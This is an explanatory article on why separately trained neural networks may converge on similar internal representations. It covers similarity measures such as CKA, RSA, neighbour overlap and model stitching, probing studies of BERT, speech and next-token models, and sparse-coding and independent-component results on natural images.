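# Why different neural networks might converge on the same intermediate representations

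## What it means for two networks to share an intermediate representation

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "ship", through a long series of additions and multiplications. Engineers choose the general layout of the calculation, but the numbers in the middle of it come from an automatic process of adjustment, so two networks with the same job could in principle do it in unrelated ways. Researchers often find, however, that networks built separately by different people, sometimes from different data, produce similar internal numbers. They call this representational convergence.

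Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, named the two extremes of how similar networks could be internally. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network has its own internal representations, incompatible with those of any other. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks end up with roughly the same representations, just as all happy families are alike in the opening line of Tolstoy's novel. Where real networks fall between these extremes depends a lot on what "the same" means.

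### Two classifiers and the same photographs

Suppose two image classifiers each take a small photograph and give it one of ten labels, such as cat or truck. Each classifier consists of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own adjustable weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that photograph. An intermediate representation of a photograph is the full list of activations that a layer between input and output produces for it. A layer of 200 neurons gives 200 numbers per photograph, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space of 200 dimensions. Two photographs are "near" each other inside a network when their points are close together in this space.

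The weights start out random. Training runs labelled photographs through the network, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, many thousands of times. The objective is the quantity that training improves, which here is accuracy in labelling photographs and for a language model is accuracy in predicting the next word. The random seed is the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Photographs and text are different modalities, or types of data.

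Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a nine-layer classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies labelled between 84.4% and 85.9% of test photographs correctly. Their similar accuracy reveals little about whether they represent the photographs in the same way, because similar outputs can come from different representations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Mehrer and colleagues therefore ran the same 1,000 photographs through every copy and recorded the activations at each layer. For one layer of one network, this gives a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each neuron. X denotes the table for the first network and Y the table for the second.

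### Why nobody compares the tables number by number

The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the network's outputs. Comparing neuron 17 in one network with neuron 17 in another could therefore show a mismatch even if the two networks compute the same function.

There is more freedom than reordering. The next layer receives X only through a product with its weights, XW. Multiply the activations by any invertible matrix A and the weights by its inverse, and

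$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW,$$

so nothing downstream changes. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from this identity. A rotation of the axes is one such A, but so is a transformation that stretches one direction a thousandfold.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a measure of sameness should not ignore the effect of every invertible A. They proved that a score unaffected by any invertible A gives the same result for any two tables whose rank equals the number of photographs, which is a realistic case when a layer has more neurons than the test set has photographs. Stretching also affects training, which progresses fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. For these reasons, they choose to ignore only rotations, reflections, reorderings and uniform changes of scale. Other uses call for different choices. For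 example, Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which each axis runs between two opposites, such as bright and dark, and rotating these would destroy the axes' meaning.

### Reading out the same information

The weakest claim is that both layers contain some piece of information, say whether the photograph shows an animal. The tool for this is a probe: a small classifier trained to read a chosen property out of a layer's activations while the network itself stays frozen. For an activation list h, the usual linear probe computes

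$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where training sets only W and b, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If a probe succeeds on both networks, the property is there in both, in a form that is easy to get at. Kornblith and colleagues trained such a classifier on every layer of several networks. In the shallower ones its accuracy climbed with depth. In a network that they had made eight times deeper it levelled off before the halfway point, a sign that the remaining layers added nothing.

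The probe has to be small because the raw pixels already hold everything that any later layer could hold about the photograph, and a powerful enough probe could extract it directly from them. Kornblith and colleagues reject mutual information, a general statistical measure of shared information, on similar grounds, because it stays the same under any invertible transformation, however drastic. But Bansal and colleagues object that linear probes underrate early layers, whose useful content no linear classifier can yet separate. Two layers can also pass the same probe while arranging the photographs quite differently.

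### Keeping the same neighbours

A more demanding test concerns that arrangement. Take photograph i, find its k nearest neighbours in network A among all the other test photographs (the gallery), do the same in network B, and count how many names appear on both lists. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is the average share:

$$s_{NN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

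Here n is the number of photographs and N(i) is the set of neighbours. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) use this form in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Klabunde and colleagues describe a variant that divides by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. This gives lower values, so figures from the two versions can't be compared directly.

We can do the calculation by hand with five photographs and k = 2. We give each layer a single neuron to keep the geometry simple, so each photograph is a point on a line.

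| Photograph | Position in A | Two nearest in A | Position in B | Two nearest in B | In common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | dog, horse | 2 | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 2 | cat, horse | 0 | cat, horse | 2 |
| horse | 5 | dog, truck | 5 | cat, ship | 0 |
| truck | 9 | horse, ship | 15 | ship, horse | 2 |
| ship | 15 | truck, horse | 9 | horse, truck | 2 |

Network B swaps the positions of the cat and the dog, and of the truck and the ship. Only the horse, in the middle, loses its neighbours. The shares of neighbours kept are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the score is 0.8. With only five photographs, though, shuffling them randomly would give an average score of 0.5.

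The same method works across modalities. Huh and colleagues fed photographs to an image network and the matching captions to a language model. Among 1,024 pairs, they measured how much each photograph's 10 nearest neighbours overlapped with those of its caption. They had first tried a stricter score and found only a weak trend. They argue for comparing neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much.

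### Keeping the same distances

Suppose a third classifier, C, places cat, dog, horse, truck and ship at 0, 6, 10, 13 and 15. Every photograph has the same two nearest neighbours as in A, so the neighbour score between A and C is a perfect 1. But the distances differ, with cat and dog 2 apart in A and 6 apart in C, and truck and ship 6 apart in A and 2 apart in C.

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, picks this up. It came from neuroscience, where Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to compare computer models with brain recordings and had no way of telling which unit of a model corresponded to which recording channel. Their way round the problem was to compare distances between stimuli, which need no such correspondence. One lists the distances between all n(n−1)/2 pairs of photographs in the first network, lists them in the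 second, and correlates the lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{corr}(d_A, d_B).$$

Across the ten distances, A and C correlate at 0.65, so the two networks share 42% of the variance in their distances (0.65² ≈ 0.42), even though their neighbours are identical.

Mehrer and colleagues report this squared correlation for their ten classifiers, computed from 499,500 distances per layer. Agreement was high in the first layer and fell with depth, to 44% in the deepest layer. When the researchers averaged the photographs in each category and compared the distances between the ten averages, agreement in that layer was 88%. So the seed mostly affected where individual photographs sat within their category, and had little effect on how the categories were arranged.

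Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, starts from a similarity matrix instead of a list of distances. After shifting each column of X and Y to an average of zero, one multiplies each table by its own transpose. Entry (i, j) of XXᵀ is then the dot product of photographs i and j, large when their activations point the same way. The linear version of CKA, from Kornblith and colleagues, measures how well the two matrices agree:

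$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

The double bars with subscript F mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change under rotation, reordering of neurons or uniform scaling. CKA was tested on ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. For a given layer in one network, the layer with the highest CKA score in another was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. Scores based on canonical correlation, an older technique, identified the corresponding layer 15.1% of the time at best.

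A and C have a CKA of 0.84 but a squared RSA correlation of 0.42. Their CKA is high because, with one neuron, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the photographs' positions, and A and C put the five photographs in the same order along the line. The same pair of layers therefore scores 1, 0.84 or 0.42 depending on the formula, even when every calculation is correct.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks criteria for a shared representation by strength. Two networks that agree exactly on all distances between inputs also agree on them up to scale. Agreement up to scale implies agreement on which distances are larger than which, and this implies that each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. None of these implications holds in reverse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes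 which inputs are related from how far apart they are.

### Swapping layers

Neighbours and distances describe a cloud of points. They leave open whether the rest of a network could use it. Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, tests that directly. One takes the layers of network A up to layer ℓ, freezes them, and feeds their output through a small connector s into the layers of network B after ℓ, also frozen:

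$$F = B_{>\ell} \circ s \circ A_{\le \ell}.$$

Only the connector is trained. The stitching penalty is the error of the combined network F minus the error of B alone. A penalty near zero means A's early layers can replace B's.

The connector must be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task on its own. Bansal and colleagues used a linear map that acts separately at each position in the image. As a control, they stitched an untrained network to a trained one, which gave a large penalty. Between trained classifiers with different seeds, the penalty was within about 3 percentage points of error at every layer. They also compared a classifier trained on labels with one that learned its representation without labels. In this comparison, the penalty for a small network was at most 3%, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across the layers.

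CKA and stitching can disagree partly because CKA counts every direction in the activations, whether or not later layers use it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding a thousand neurons of pure noise to a layer. This lowers CKA, but a stitching connector can multiply the noise by zero. Stitching can also show that a layer from a better-trained network improves a weaker one while the reverse swap does damage, an asymmetry that no symmetric score can show.

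A successful stitch does not guarantee matching representations, however. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small networks could be joined with high accuracy even between layers far apart, provided the layer supplying the activations came later in its network than the receiving layer did in the other. They suspect that the connector produces activations that differ from those the receiving layers normally get but happen to lead to the right answers. The meanings of "same" can therefore be ranked only roughly, since two networks can meet a higher-ranked one without meeting a lower-ranked one.

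### Matching features and algorithms

Suppose network A has one neuron whose activation tracks the amount of fur in a photograph and another that tracks wheels. Network B's two neurons carry the sum and the difference of fur and wheels, each divided by √2. B's layer is a rotated and reflected copy of A's, so any two photographs are equally far apart in both layers. The neighbour score, RSA and CKA therefore all equal 1, even though no neuron in B tracks fur alone.

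To detect this, one pairs up individual neurons. In the version that Klabunde and colleagues describe, each neuron j of A gets a partner m(j) in B, chosen so that their activations over the test photographs correlate as strongly as possible, and the score is the average over the D pairs:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\mathrm{corr}\big(X_j, Y_{m(j)}\big).$$

If fur and wheels vary independently and by equal amounts, the best pairing here gives 0.71. A looser test allows each neuron to match a weighted combination of the other network's neurons, and by that test A and B agree again. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* applies a similar test to 20 image classifiers trained identically except for their starting weights, scoring 36,596 dimensions of their activity by how well the other networks predicted each one. Which test is right depends on whether individual neurons are meaningful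 units or whether a network's features, the properties it represents, lie along other directions.

The strongest claim is that two networks run the same algorithm, which they may not do even if they share features. For example, two classifiers might both have features for hulls and open water, but one might label ships by the hull and the other by the water. They would still give the same answers on most photographs. To tell them apart, one has to trace how the weights carry features from layer to layer, or change an activation and check whether the label changes. No single formula summarizes the results.

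Whether networks converge therefore depends on which kind of similarity is meant. Separately trained networks might share readable information and neighbours but not distances, or distances but not algorithms. Possible causes of the similarities that turn out to be real include the data, the task, and the habits of the people who train the networks and measure them.

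## Evidence that trained networks recover the stages of older pipelines

For decades, engineers built language and speech software as a series of stages, each with a recognisable job, such as tagging parts of speech. Researchers later trained neural networks without any of these stages and found something like them inside, which any explanation of convergence has to account for. Similarly, the first layers of image networks usually develop edge detectors that look like the ones engineers used to design. Language is a more demanding case because the old software had many stages in a fixed order.

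The observation contains three claims. The first is that the network contains the information that each classical stage computed. The second is that this information becomes available in the classical order, from the early layers to the late ones. The third and strongest is that the network uses the result of one stage to compute the next, as the older pipelines did. The second claim could be true without the third. For example, part-of-speech information might appear early just because it is easy to compute, even if no later layer uses it.

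### The classical language pipeline

A typical system from before the neural era ran a sentence such as "Maria Lopez told Barclays that she had lost her card" through several programs in turn. A tagger labelled each word with its part of speech, such as past-tense verb for "told" and noun for "card". A parser worked out the syntax, including that "Maria Lopez" is the subject of "told". An entity recogniser marked Maria Lopez as a person and Barclays as an organisation. A semantic role labeller identified who did what to whom, with Lopez as the teller and Barclays as the recipient. Finally, a coreference program linked "she" and "her" to Lopez.

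Each program took the output of earlier ones as its input. The parser needed the tags because many English words, such as "love", can be either a noun or a verb. If the tagger mislabelled a word, the parser usually relied on the wrong tag, and no later program corrected it.

### The BERT experiment

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had none of these programs. Google trained it mainly to fill in hidden words in English text. It is a transformer, a type of network in which each layer has an attention block, which moves information between words, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word's activations separately. Each block adds its result to a running total, a list of numbers for each word, which passes to the next layer.

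In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) looked for the stages of the classical natural language processing (NLP) pipeline in BERT's layers. They froze BERT and trained probes on a set of labelling tasks that included the classical ones. Every task used a format called edge probing, in which the probe receives BERT's activations for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label. For semantic roles, it might receive the activations for "told" and "Barclays" and predict "recipient". For coreference, it might receive the activations for "she" and "Maria Lopez" and predict whether they are the same person. The probe receives nothing from the rest of the sentence, so any information about the context must come from the activations that BERT computed for those words.

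The researchers located each task in the network with two statistics. The first relies on the fact that the probe reads a weighted mix of all the layers:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}.$$

Here the superscript (ℓ) marks the activations of word i at layer ℓ, L is the number of layers, and γ is an overall scale. The weights s are positive, add up to 1, and are trained with the rest of the probe. The centre of gravity, Σ ℓ·s_ℓ, is the average layer number under these weights. A high value means the probe drew mostly on deep layers.

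The other statistic, the expected layer, comes from a series of probes. Probe ℓ can read only layers 0 to ℓ. Its gain Δ_ℓ is the amount by which its score beats that of probe ℓ−1, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}.$$

Some invented scores for a four-layer network show how this works.

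| Layers the probe can read | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech score | 80 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| Coreference score | 60 | 62 | 66 | 76 | 80 |

Part-of-speech tagging gains 10, 4, 1 and 0 points from layers 1 to 4, so its expected layer is 1.4. Coreference gains 2, 4, 10 and 4 points, so its expected layer is 2.8. The expected layer marks the depth at which the network has added most of the information the probe uses, whereas the centre of gravity shows which layers the probe weights most heavily when it can read all of them.

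In BERT, information for the tasks appeared in the order an engineer would expect: part-of-speech tagging, parsing, entities, semantic roles and then coreference. Syntactic information tended to sit in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over much of the network.

This order is an average over many sentences, and single sentences often departed from it. Tenney and colleagues tracked the probes' predictions layer by layer in individual sentences. In a sentence about a player who "smoked" Toronto in the playoffs, probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a place. Deeper in the network, a probe identified Toronto as the thing the player smoked, and the entity label then changed to an organisation, the sports team. In another sentence, the early probes labelled "today" as a date, and later ones labelled "China Today" as a broadcaster, with matching changes to the semantic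 roles. A classical pipeline can't revise an earlier label this way, because information flows only from lower stages to higher ones. So even the original result fits the engineers' pipeline only in outline. The experiment also couldn't test whether one stage uses another, because the probes only read from BERT and changed nothing in it.

### What a successful probe shows

The finding holds only if the probes were too weak to learn the tasks by themselves. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own, using ELMo, an earlier language model whose recurrent layers pass information along the sentence one word at a time. For their control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels, which it kept wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have represented these random labels, so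 a probe can do well on them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe and task | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, parts of speech | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, parts of speech | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, syntactic links | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

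A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units predicted random labels almost as accurately as real ones, and for links between words it was slightly more accurate on the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on random part-of-speech labels to 80.6% and left its accuracy on the real ones at 97.2%.

The choice of score also affected which layer ranked higher. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because words are easier to recognise from it, which helps a probe that memorises.

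This is a problem for the BERT result because edge probes also have a hidden layer. The expected layer is probably less affected than the centre of gravity. Every probe in the series can read layer 0, which holds the words before any processing, so most of what memorising can achieve should already be in the starting score and not in the gains. The centre of gravity's weights, however, could shift towards whichever layers make words easiest to recognise.

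Control tasks have critics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a random label attached to a word type stays the same in every context, so "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. Unlike real tagging, such a task is best solved by memorising each word's label and guessing the most frequent label for unfamiliar words. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe can memorise, but not whether it did so on the real task. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents them as the answer to the worry that high accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity.

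Neither side of this dispute addresses whether the network uses the information that probes find. Even a highly selective probe can read out a property that no later layer uses. The claim that the information is present holds up under the control tasks, at least where simple probes find it, as the linear probes did for parts of speech.

### Objections to the order

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the BERT result using GridLoc, a probe that takes account of a word's position in the sentence as well as the layer. They also checked how results varied with the random seed and the stage of the probe's training. They concluded that the evidence for a pipeline-like separation between layers was inconclusive. They found regularities in where BERT holds linguistic information, some of them stronger than the ones by layer. They accept that BERT's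 structure has a linguistic basis but dispute that depth explains it.

Another test is whether other models have the same order. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, probed two relatives of BERT with different training objectives. ELECTRA, which learns to spot words that another model has swapped in, held linguistic information in deeper layers than BERT. XLNet, which predicts words in many different orders, held it in earlier layers than BERT. The paper also found a flaw in the mixing weights used to compute the centre of gravity. A layer with large activations can contribute a lot to the mix even with a small weight, so a low weight doesn't necessarily mean that a layer is unimportant.

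By 2022, there was strong evidence that the stages were present in trained networks. Their order looked like a tendency in averages, and its strength depended on the model and the statistic. This is still much more than chance would produce. The different depths in ELECTRA and XLNet also concern where the information is located, and two networks can place the same stages at different depths but in the same order.

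### Sounds inside speech recognisers

Older speech recognition systems converted audio into acoustic measurements, matched these to phones (the individual sounds of speech), looked up words in a pronunciation dictionary, and used a language model to choose between candidate sentences. Belinkov and Glass (2017) studied a network trained to convert audio directly to letters, without phone labels. They trained probes to predict the phone in each short slice of audio. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output.

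The fall in phonetic detail is as informative as the rise. A network trained to produce spelling can be expected to lose this detail near the end, since English spelling often departs from sound. The cumulative probes used to compute BERT's expected layers would miss such a fall, because each probe also reads all the earlier layers, where the lost information is still available.

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) found a longer sequence in wav2vec 2.0, a speech network that trains on unlabelled recordings by picking out the true content of a hidden stretch from a set of decoys. They measured how strongly each layer correlated with several kinds of information. The early layers matched acoustic features best, and successively later layers best matched phones, word identity and word meaning. The deepest layers resembled the input more closely again, as one might expect from a network that has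 to recover hidden sound. In versions trained further to transcribe speech, the top layers had changed most and this renewed resemblance had largely disappeared. The early part of the sequence, from sound to phones, therefore appeared under two quite different objectives, while the final part depended on the output the network had to produce.

### Stages in models that predict the next word

BERT reads a whole sentence at once, whereas current large language models read from left to right and predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Such a model has to turn its representation of the text into a prediction, and the classical pipeline had no stage for that. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed four stages and looked for them in the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi model families.

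| Stage | Proposed job | Main sign |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join fragments into words and names | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of the context | Probes improve quickly, but predictions hardly do |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens multiply |
| Residual sharpening | Clear away features and candidates that add noise | Neurons that lower the probability of tokens come to outnumber the others |

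One study tracked how predictions form inside a model with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to produce a provisional prediction. In the first half of the network, the provisional prediction stayed far from the final one. Around the midpoint it began to move closer, as neurons that promote particular tokens appeared. These neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the network, then gave way to neurons that suppress tokens.

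The resemblance to the old pipeline is loose. Joining fragments into words matches an early step in classical software, but feature engineering covers everything from syntax to meaning, with the simpler syntactic features coming first. The last two stages exist because the objective is prediction. Lad and colleagues also call the scheme a hypothesis, and say the stages have fuzzy boundaries and that several can run at the same time. Their measurements are averages over a million tokens, so the processing of any particular word may differ.

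Their other experiment tested the order directly. They deleted one layer at a time, or swapped two neighbouring layers, and measured how the predictions changed. Models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, with exceptions at the ends of the network. Removing or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two in the Pythia models. In the middle, swapping layers did less damage than deleting one, which the researchers take as a sign that some operations give the same result in either order. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that only the first layer of a transformer was crucial and that deleting any other barely affected performance.

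A strict pipeline would fail if its stages were reordered, because a parser run before the tagger would have no tags to read. Transformers can keep working when their layers are removed or reordered, partly because each layer adds to a running total, so a missing layer leaves the rest of the total in place. Image networks with the same kind of additive connection also tolerate the loss of a layer, while those without it don't. But the experiment moves layers by only one place, and a stage that spans ten layers could lose one and still do most of its job. The results therefore rule out a pipeline in which every layer depends on the exact output of the one before it, but they are compatible with broad stages whose layers do overlapping work.

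### Whether the order recurs across recent models

Results from 2026 cover far more models, and the best evidence is for the earliest stage. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how twelve models from eight families assemble words from fragments. In all of them, the assembly took place in the first 6 to 30% of the layers. The number of layers it took depended on how the model tracks word order. Models with rotary position encoding, which marks positions by rotating vectors inside the attention block, needed one to five layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each position needed five to ten. This variation is one reason to compare sequences of stages across models instead of layer numbers.

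Steps that come much later can also recur. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) divides the way a model solves maths word problems into four successive bands of layers. The pattern appeared first in Llama-3.3-70B (80 layers), then in Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) and Qwen-2.5-14B (48 layers). The models also failed in similar ways. Filler text without digits did no harm, filler with digits lowered accuracy slightly, and distracting statements that looked relevant to the problem lowered it most. Three model families is a small sample, but they come from different companies.

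The evidence is more mixed for syntax and meaning. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) examined DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, without training any probes. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences that share a sequence of parts of speech but differ in meaning, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paraphrased each original sentence. At each layer, they scored how well the neighbourhoods in one set of sentences matched those in another, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (every sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both).

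The pairs with matching syntax scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers kept the order of the tokens, and above 0.4 when they averaged over the tokens. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers, then high from the central layers almost to the end. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, gave similar results. Meaning therefore emerges after syntax, as the BERT study found, but syntax doesn't fade once meaning has emerged. The researchers say their results only partially confirm the pipeline.

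The order can also recur in ways other than depth. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond: they may have the same function, emerge at the same time in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to similar components, or occupy similar places among the weights. Trott then tracked attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) that look mainly at the previous token, a behaviour that word assembly needs. Across nine random seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, such heads appeared at very similar points in training, though earlier in the larger models. The measurement shows where the heads attend, but not what would happen without them.

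Models seem to differ most in their later layers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The early figure may not reflect learned similarity, because untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 against one another. The drop is harder to dismiss, since it exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models.

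### Whether later stages use earlier ones

Testing whether one step uses the result of another requires intervening on the activations, which Busigin and Pinter did for word assembly in Llama 2-7B, a 32-layer model. They took words that the model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) treats as one token and forced a split, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They measured success with a score called canonicity, the similarity near the end of the network between the activations for the last fragment and those for the intact word. The split "po" + "or" scored 0.91, while "err" + "or" scored only 0.48 as a version of "error". Words with higher scores also led to more similar predictions. In the best-assembled fifth of words, the model's top prediction for the next token matched the one it gave for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the worst fifth.

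The researchers tested this with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. "Poor" and "error" share their second fragment, so any difference between the runs must come from the first. The researchers copied the output of the attention block in layer 1 from the "poor" run into the "error" run and let the model finish. Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap between the unpatched run and a full reconstruction of the other word. The same kind of copy closed only 6.2% of the gap in ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", against 50.8% for split words on a comparable measure.

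They then used pairs that share the first fragment, such as "folder" and "food". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, whereas copying the MLP output closed 53%. The attention block thus carries information about the first fragment to the second, and the MLP combines the two. This is direct evidence that a later step uses the output of an earlier one. The evidence is limited to English words that the tokenizer can also write as a single token, and both steps belong to the same early stage.

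Evidence of this quality is scarcer for the classical sequence from tags to coreference. Acevedo and colleagues came close by removing information from DeepSeek-V3's activations. They averaged the activations of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, expecting the differing meanings to cancel out and leave the syntax, and subtracted the component of each sentence's activations along this average. They did the same for meaning, with an average over translations into six languages. Removing syntax lowered the semantic scores more than removing meaning lowered the syntactic ones, which hardly changed. One would expect this asymmetry if the model built meaning on top of syntax. It could also arise if the two overlap in the activations, because the researchers measured the effect on the similarity scores and did not test whether later layers could still function.

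In a related test, Usama and Chang found evidence that models did not use the information a probe detected. They trained the probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model's answer was right, then applied it to another model's activations, where it was correct 66% of the time. Deleting the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of the models' answers. However, whether an answer is correct was never a stage in any pipeline, and the probe had found little information that a model could have used, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time.

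## The view that the statistics of the data fix the representation

The networks compared so far differ in size, design and objective, but they all learned from similar data: photographs of the physical world, recordings of speech, or text that people wrote. These data contain statistical regularities. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August". One explanation for convergence is that such regularities make some representations better than others, so any competent network learns the better ones, whatever its objective.

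This idea is older than modern networks. In the 1960s, the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of animals that respond to edges at particular places and angles. Horace Barlow later suggested that this is because an edge is a "suspicious coincidence", in which many pixels change together along a line, as they would almost never do by chance. An edge detector can describe the whole edge once, while a list of pixels repeats the same information many times. Barlow called removing this repetition redundancy reduction, and a code that achieves it is efficient. If Barlow was right, a program that only searched for an efficient code for photographs should end up with edge detectors.

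### Edge filters from photographs alone

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wrote such a program. They assumed that a small patch of a photograph is a weighted sum of basic patterns:

$$I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

I(x,y) is the brightness of a pixel. The patterns φ are the same for every patch, and the coefficients a, which change from patch to patch, give the amount of each pattern. The program chose both to minimise

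$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and the weighted sum. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, weighted by λ. One choice of S, leaving out a scaling constant, is log(1 + a²). With this choice, two patterns with coefficients of 1 each have a total penalty of 2 log 2, or 1.39. One pattern with a coefficient of √2 has the same sum of squares but a penalty of only log 3, or 1.10. The program therefore favours patterns that allow it to describe each patch with a few large coefficients and many near zero, which is called a sparse code. The assumption is that any one scene contains only a few of the many things that scenes can contain.

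The training data were patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The photographs had no labels, and the program's only task was to describe them. The 192 patterns began as random noise. For each patch, the program held the patterns fixed and found the best coefficients. After every 100 patches, it adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. The patterns settled after about 400,000 patches, and the vast majority looked like short pieces of edge, each with its own position, angle and width. They resembled the preferred stimuli of the cells in the visual cortex but were somewhat stubbier. Two other choices of S gave similar results.

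The edges came from the photographs, not from a bias built into the program. When Olshausen and Field gave it artificial images made of isolated bright pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they gave it images made of stripes covering the whole patch, it learned the stripes.

### Filters with independent outputs

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, reached a similar result with a different goal. They looked for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. A filter is a grid of weights that turns a patch into one number, as a neuron in a network's first layer does. Their algorithm passes each output through an S-shaped function and adjusts the filters to make the combined outputs as varied as possible, which discourages filters from duplicating each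 other. From 17,595 patches of photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes, it learned 144 filters. Most were localised and oriented, and runs from random starting weights gave similar results.

Independence is a much stronger requirement than a lack of correlation. Many different sets of filters remove every correlation between pairs of outputs, and Bell and Sejnowski computed two of them for comparison. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, gives wave-shaped filters that cover the whole patch. Zero-phase whitening, which removes the correlations while changing the image as little as possible, gives filters that are spots one pixel wide. Bell and Sejnowski also measured the sparseness of the outputs by kurtosis, which is high when a filter barely responds to most patches but responds strongly to a few.

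| Method | Extra requirement | Resulting filters | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Filters are perpendicular | Waves across the whole patch | 3.74 |
| Zero-phase whitening | Filter matrix is symmetric | Spots one pixel wide | 4.5 |
| Independent components | Outputs are independent | Mostly local edges | 10.04 |

All three methods used the same photographs, so the representation depended on the criterion for a good code as well as on the data. This is compatible with the data view, because sparseness and independence are general criteria that contain no information about what photographs look like. But it means that "the data fix the representation" is shorthand for the data and the criterion fixing it together, and that two learners with different criteria can learn different representations from the same data.

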